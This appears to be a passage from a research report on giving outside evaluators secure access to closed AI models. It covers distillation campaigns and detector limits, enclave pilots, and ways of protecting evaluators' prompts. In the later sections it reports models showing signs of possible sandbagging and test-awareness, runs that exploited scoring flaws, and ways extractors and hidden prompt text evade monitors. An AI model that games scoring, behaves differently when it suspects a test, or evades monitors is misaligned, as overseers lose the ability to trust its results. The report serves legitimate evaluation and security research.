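- When the attackers' accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that was both accurate and well calibrated. In the main tests they made up 14–50%, far more than a real provider would see.
- Groups of 3 or 10 accounts running an ordinary mathematics benchmark set off a related detector in 87–88% of weeks, about as often as a real copying campaign did (86%).

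Khilar explains the limit by supposing that in a share π of weeks, some honest group behaves exactly like the attackers. A detector that catches the attackers with probability P also flags that honest group with probability P, so false alarms occur in at least πP of all weeks. Keeping the false alarm rate at or below α therefore requires P ≤ α/π. If honest lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks and the host tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 10% of campaigns.

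In these tests, Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that no detector caught transferred at most 42% as much skill as an easily detected one. This result comes from one very small model and one benchmark. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the published record includes all 184 predictions made before the experiments, 74 of which failed.

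Query monitoring works much better when accounts are also linked by other evidence. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of them, but only when it was also given the campaign's size and its thresholds were chosen using the test data.

### Campaigns that developers have reported

By February 2026, OpenAI had told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic has published the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

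| Company accused | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the three companies reported in February |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | as above |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million | as above |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | more than 3,500 |
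| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

If the average reply was 500 tokens long, the Alibaba exchanges contained up to about 160 GB of information, more than the 144 GB compressed copy of the example model's weights. Nobody could rebuild the weights from that text, but ordinary accounts can carry far more traffic than a research programme's 10 GB limit allows.

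Anthropic identified the accounts mostly from evidence beyond the content of any single request. In the February cases, it relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, sometimes corroborated by other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata on the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, and according to Khilar, Anthropic used this to link the accounts.

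The operators also adapted. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba used, the traffic moved quickly to another.

Relays are the hardest campaigns to detect from queries alone. In one ten-day operation, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. These were real people's questions, sent at an ordinary pace. If the mix in each account also looks ordinary, then by Khilar's inequality a monitor that sees only queries cannot distinguish them from ordinary use. Anthropic still found the operation, presumably through metadata.

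These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject and used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by publication. Khilar also cites a joint US government advisory describing industrial-scale campaigns. The advisory adds some support but may rest partly on the developers' reports.

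The same caution applies to the defences. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that they had cut harvested data by about 90–99%, but called the evidence early. The company also claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has independently audited these results. The results also cover only data taken from Anthropic, and some attackers may have moved to other providers.

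All of these cases involve ordinary outputs and the model's written reasoning, and none involves a vetted outside researcher misusing access to activations or gradients. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety, because so few outsiders have had this access and a careful thief might go unnoticed. The closest known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, after the company had given them to approved researchers. False credentials are a more familiar problem. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes among the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

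### Why honest research looks like extraction

A detector trained on customers' traffic would flag much of what interpretability researchers do.

| Honest work | What the log shows | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse dictionary | Hundreds of millions of varied inputs, all read at one layer | Bulk copying |
| Activation patching | Many pairs of almost identical prompts | Differencing |
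| Probing every layer | The same prompts read 60 times | Averaging away noise |
| Running a benchmark | Similar questions from several team members | Distillation |

Even a detector with good error rates raises mostly false alarms when extractors are rare. Suppose one of a host's 1,000 researchers is extracting the model, and the detector catches extractors 90% of the time and flags 1% of honest researchers. On average it flags about ten honest researchers and 0.9 extractors, so a flagged researcher has only about an 8% chance of being the extractor.

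If the host ran the test every week and the errors were independent, it would raise about 520 false alarms a year, and each honest researcher would have a 41% chance of at least one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would give about one false alarm for each true one. The rate Anthropic claims may sound similar, but it is much less reassuring because it applies to individual requests. A researcher who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one.

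Ten flagged researchers are few enough for a person to check. The reviewer can compare the data each one took with their stated purpose and ask about anything odd. Automatic bans would be a poor choice, because a university team that lost access halfway through a study would suffer far more than a reseller that can open another account. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, which makes sense against resellers with thousands of accounts.

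The 1% rate is probably optimistic too, because so much honest work resembles extraction. In Khilar's inequality, a programme where somebody trains a dictionary every week has π = 1, so a detector that uses only queries and must keep false alarms to 1% of weeks can catch at most 1% of the thieves who imitate that work. A log with stated purposes and approved code gives an auditor more evidence. But a dishonest researcher could run an ordinary dictionary job and misuse the activations afterwards, leaving the same log as an honest researcher. The host can prevent this only by limiting what the job releases, for example by training the dictionary on its own machines.

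### Logging prompts that evaluators want to hide

The prompts would be the most useful part of the log to an auditor, but they are also the part that outside evaluators most want to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a conflict in which each side needs information that the other has reason to hide. A developer that sees the test questions could train on them, even by accident. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows the scoring method could also improve its score without improving the model, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran differently during them.

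Developers have reason to monitor evaluators because they want assurance that evaluators stay within the agreed limits and handle sensitive access securely. Some developers also offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator may have no way to check this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's interface. Outsiders also can't easily see whether a developer obeys the EU Code's ban on storing test inputs without permission.

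Letting developers see the tests could help evaluators. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff said they could have helped more if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could offer much of that help by giving evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, which would compromise the evaluators' independence less.

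Most of the log doesn't need to be kept secret from the developer. The developer can see the accounts, the amount of data released and the running totals without seeing the evaluator's questions, though the choice of layers may hint at what the evaluator is looking for. To keep the prompts private, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

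An enclave could do part of the intermediary's job. The host would encrypt the prompts with a key that exists only inside the enclave, and both sides would sign a list of questions that the monitor may ask about them, such as whether any account has sent more than 100 pairs of near-identical prompts. The enclave would reject any other question and output only yes or no, so each run would reveal at most one bit about the evaluator's tests. An evaluator could appeal an alarm by submitting an explanation, which the same software would check without showing it to the developer.

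This would let evaluators verify a promise about monitoring, but it would not guarantee that no log exists. A successful attack on the hardware could expose the stored prompts. Attestation proves which monitor ran, but the developer could still keep another copy of the prompts unless the model also runs in the enclave. If the judge is a language model, text hidden in the prompts could mislead it, and if that model is open, a dishonest evaluator could practise on a copy. Simple rules, such as counting near-identical pairs, avoid this problem but catch only the kinds of extraction that both sides anticipated when they signed the list.

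## Pilots with closed models and the safeguards they used

Developers and outside evaluators have worked together to try some of these safeguards, mostly on small jobs. Three trials used PySyft, software in which the owner of a secret approves code before it runs. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed an evaluation in an enclave, using public data in place of their secrets. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, let an outside evaluator search a private training set. In August 2026, Google announced tests of one of its closed models on prompts that Google could not read.

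According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company has let METR and Apollo Research read reasoning traces, the model's written reasoning during a test, in their evaluations since GPT-5.

| | 2024 rehearsal | Private training set | Gemini tests, 2026 | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | GPT-2, standing in for a closed model | Over 200,000 documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | OpenAI's models since GPT-5 |
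| What outsiders could run | Code that both sides approved | Code that the host approved | Their own secret prompts | Their own evaluations |
| What outsiders received | The result of the job | A summary of the matches | The model's replies | Replies and reasoning traces |
| Safeguards | Enclave, joint approval, shared log | Mock data, code review, inspection of results | Enclave, joint approval, allow-list for hidden code | Not published |
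| Time | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Main finding | Nearly all the time went on people's decisions | Keyword search found 57–79% of the target documents | The set-up worked; no scores published | Traces changed how evaluators read the results |
| Not tested | Real secrets, large models | Proof that the host ran the job honestly | Model internals, models too big for one GPU | Activations |

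None of the four published a cost.

### The 2024 rehearsal

The institute used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, as stand-in test data. Each organisation set up a small cluster of servers, and the evaluation ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

Trask and colleagues found that moving the model and data into the enclave, running the job and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of the 28-minute process. The other 96% of the time was spent writing, discussing and approving the code. Participants found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

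The 28 minutes don't include setting up the servers or getting permission within each organisation. Trask and colleagues listed the time needed to collect those approvals as one of their three measures for the trial, but published no figure for it. That figure would probably be more useful to a university team planning a study, since a month of legal review would delay the work more than a half-hour call.

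Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation itself. They also argue that the foundational research problems are solved and that extending the method to the largest models requires only engineering. Trask and colleagues were more cautious, listing as an open research problem that the timing of messages between GPUs in large clusters could leak information about the model. The attacks on enclaves published in 2025 and 2026 also support the cautious view.

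Beers and Toner conclude that owners of AI systems can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their evidence is the 2024 rehearsal and an earlier project with Dailymotion, a French video platform. In the Dailymotion project, outside researchers tested whether the recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and the company avoided an extensive legal review because nobody outside saw the data. These results are useful, but neither project exposed the internals of a closed language model, so the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

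In both projects, the owner could also refuse any question. Beers and Toner see this as a weakness that technology can't fix, and suggest laws that would require companies to accept important research. They cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to make internal information available to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

### A search through private training data

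In EleutherAI's trial, the evaluator checked a model's training data for information about biological agents, using three fairly harmless ones as examples: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The UK institute supplied a private collection of documents rich in this material, and EleutherAI mixed it with ordinary web text. The evaluator then submitted a keyword search, which flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

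| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

EleutherAI could fill in the last column only because it knew which documents were relevant. With a developer's real training data, an evaluator would not know how many relevant documents the search had missed. A match would still prove that the material was there, but an empty result would be weak evidence that it was absent. EleutherAI advises measuring a search's accuracy on other data before running it remotely. The same applies to any probe or feature that a researcher wants to run over private conversations.

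Many of the documents the search missed described products and laboratory reagents. Someone had to read them to discover this, and EleutherAI suggests that a developer might release small samples so that evaluators can find such patterns themselves. That would help evaluators improve the search but violate a summary-only rule.

The trial also gave the evaluator no proof that EleutherAI had run the approved code on the promised data, a problem EleutherAI leaves for later work. An enclave could prove which code ran and which file it read, but not that the developer had trained its model on that file. EleutherAI also suggests using the same method on activations, gradients and weights.

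### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's tests with AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the benchmark consortium MLCommons. "Double-blind" means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's replies either.

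AVERI used prompts from a part of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. For AVERI's test, Google sent the weights into an enclave with a single H100 GPU. AVERI could decrypt the prompts and replies, and its staff graded the replies. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

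The general design in Trask and colleagues' 2026 paper sends only aggregate scores to the evaluator, but in this test AVERI's staff had to read individual replies to grade them. That added little risk for Google, because customers could already get replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through its ordinary interface. The test therefore mainly protected the evaluators' prompts. It provides much less evidence about whether a developer can safely give outsiders something that customers don't already get.

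Even the protection for the prompts was incomplete, because Google verified its own attestation and some of its code was closed to inspection. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and promises not to log prompts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues reply that such promises could still fail by accident. They cite research that found signs of benchmark leakage in the training of about half of 31 models, but they cite no case in which a developer broke a no-logging agreement.

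Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts, running time or cost. Their figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements of these runs. Readers can tell that the two organisations got the system working, but not how safely the model answered.

The set-up would also need to be much bigger for larger models. The GPU had 80 GB of memory, so the earlier example model, with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to use clusters of many machines.

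They also speculate that an enclave could help test for dangerous cyber abilities, because a model that altered its own weights or surroundings would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. This would work only if the enclave kept measuring its software during the run. The pilot's design measures each layer as it loads, so it would not catch a later change.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, covering evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes plans but reports no results.

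### Whether outsiders have had activations

No published pilot seems to have let an outside researcher read activations from a closed frontier model under technical safeguards. The closest test ran in Tinfoil's enclaves and used an open-weight model.

Outsiders may have had this access under other arrangements. Trask and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators need and receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations and steering. They say these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the developer, such as being its employees, but they cite no specific cases. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

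Reasoning traces are the deepest access to a closed model that these pilots document, and they have already changed how evaluators interpret their results. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to retrain it or block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended on believing it was being tested.

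Human review had a similarly large effect on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. The model's results first suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

However, traces contain only what the model writes down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unstated awareness of being tested about six times as often as stated awareness, so an evaluator with only traces could miss most of it. OpenAI promises "reasoning traces and other intermediate artifacts" where evaluators need them to study deception or awareness of being tested, but its guidance doesn't mention activations.

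### What an enclave can settle between the two sides

Bucknall and colleagues formally define a mutual privacy problem between a model's owner and an evaluator. Let P_M be the information the owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M the information the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M.

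The Gemini test required Google's weights and AVERI's prompts, but neither party needed to see the other's, so an enclave suits this case well.

A request for activations is harder to meet. Bucknall and colleagues list activations among the things evaluators may require, but also count them as the owner's private information to the extent that someone could use them to rebuild the model. If the evaluator has to examine the activations directly, the enclave would have to release what the owner wants to protect. The two sides can avoid this only by changing the requirement, for example so that the evaluator receives a probe's accuracy instead of the activations.

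Some conflicts between evaluators and model owners can be resolved without advanced technology. For example, an evaluator needs to know that the tested model is the one customers get, while the owner may not want to reveal details of its versions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that carries no other information. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the owner assigned the identifiers honestly.

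### Risk ratings and industry guidance

In their matrix of access types and risks, Hurel and colleagues rate a type of access as high-risk when an attack would be much harder without it.

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safety training | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain querying | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
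| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

Reading internals looks less dangerous in this matrix than is often assumed. The matrix rates the risk of bypassing safety training lower for reading internals than for ordinary querying, and the high rating for theft covers access to weights as well as activations. A developer could reasonably allow limited, read-only access to activations while refusing steering, but researchers would then be unable to run causal tests.

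Hurel and colleagues match risks with controls and say who is responsible for each control. The developer alone is responsible for the technical controls, such as enclaves, environments that block exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, such as security training, screening of staff and reviews of session logs. Contracts would require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and would protect good-faith research from legal claims.

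Their list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, although they rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. The closest item is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. The list therefore offers little guidance to a host that wants to allow steering.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published guidance on outside assessments in August 2025. It advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data. It also recommends that assessors show they can handle sensitive access before they receive it. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of assessments to the developer.

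Hurel and colleagues take a similar view of data minimisation but add that the developer's environment should make it technically difficult to extract more than an evaluation needs while still giving adequate access. Neither document sets a numerical limit, for example on outgoing data, so a developer and an evaluator could both accept the principle and still disagree about individual requests.

In its guidance, OpenAI concentrates on whether results are valid, and asks evaluators to report the tools, the budget and any signs that the model cheated, refused or recognised the test. The guidance also contains a warning for hosts that cap queries, since a tight query budget could make a dangerous model look safe. In the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

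At 17 bits per token, 100 million tokens contain at most about 210 MB, slightly more than the 200 MB allotted to each of the 50 teams in the earlier example. The real leak would be smaller, because the total probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes. A host can also keep the transcripts on its own machines and count only the data that leaves them.

### The case for withholding internals

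Developers have a serious commercial reason to keep their models' internals private. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Knowing about the safeguards could also help someone get around them.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that few organisations can currently do rigorous and secure assessments. It considers a representative version of the model and existing documentation sufficient for many independent tests. Auditing experiments give this position some support. In *AuditBench*, the best tools needed only text. The large corrections to the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 results also came from reasoning traces and careful review of transcripts, without access to activations.

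The argument weakens when the developer's own safety claims depend on internals. The Frontier Model Forum describes confirmation, which can include repeating the developer's tests, as one of the main purposes of outside assessment. But an outsider with access only to text can't repeat Anthropic's analysis of test awareness in Mythos Preview, for example. The Forum accepts that full replication may be impossible when it would reveal sensitive intellectual property, but then readers have to trust the developer's result.

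A developer could meet this need by granting much less than general access. It could let an outside team rerun the published analysis on the developer's machines with the team's own prompts, and get back the same kinds of percentages the developer has already published. This would reveal little more about the architecture than the developer's own report did.

### Contracts, secure rooms and placed staff

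Some organisations may prefer to limit what people do and where they go, rather than what data the software returns. Lawyers and security staff are familiar with these arrangements, which often suit exploratory research better.

| Arrangement | What limits the leak | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a no-logging promise | Fear of a lawsuit and loss of access | Proof that the prompts stayed private |
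| Secure room at the developer | What a person can carry out | Privacy from the host, and convenience |
| Staff placed inside the developer | Supervision and a duty of confidentiality | Some independence |
| Enclave with limits on output | Hardware and software | Freedom to explore |

Contracts require little computing and can cover behaviour that software can't detect, such as passing results to a rival. But they don't stop a thief who takes over an account, and a lawsuit can't recover weights that have already spread. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 shows the danger of relying on approval alone.

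Working in a secure room avoids most of this problem. Suppose a researcher can view any activation on the developer's screens but can leave with only a 100-page handwritten notebook. At about 650 tokens a page, the notebook holds at most about 140 kB, so removing the 144 GB compressed copy from the earlier example would take roughly a million notebooks. The researcher could still remember facts such as the number of layers, so the developer would also need a confidentiality agreement.

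This arrangement would have let a team follow up on an odd transcript, such as the Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6, without asking for new approval at each step. But Beers and Toner note that research is hard to scale when it depends on secure facilities, long legal agreements or limits on the questions researchers can ask. In a secure room, the host can also easily see the evaluator's prompts unless the developer agrees not to monitor the session.

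**Vetting** works best combined with the other arrangements. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This favours established organisations, which have security staff and can wait for clearance, over small university groups. A developer could reduce this disadvantage by screening less where the technical limits are strict, for example when a team receives only 60 probe scores.

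**Embedded evaluators**, who come from outside organisations but work inside the developer, could get the deepest access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to accept them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They could read raw activations, talk to the people who trained the model and notice problems that no approved query would have covered.

An embedded evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish, or whom the developer can remove after an unwelcome finding, is less independent than a remote researcher with narrower access. The developer would also learn much about the evaluator's methods, a kind of information the Gemini pilot carefully concealed. A developer can host only a few embedded evaluators, so most academic researchers would still need remote access.

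Embedded evaluators could make that remote access more trustworthy by checking that the host's logs are complete, that the output limits apply to every account, and that approved code ran on the model and data the developer had promised. EleutherAI's trial could not prove the last of these.
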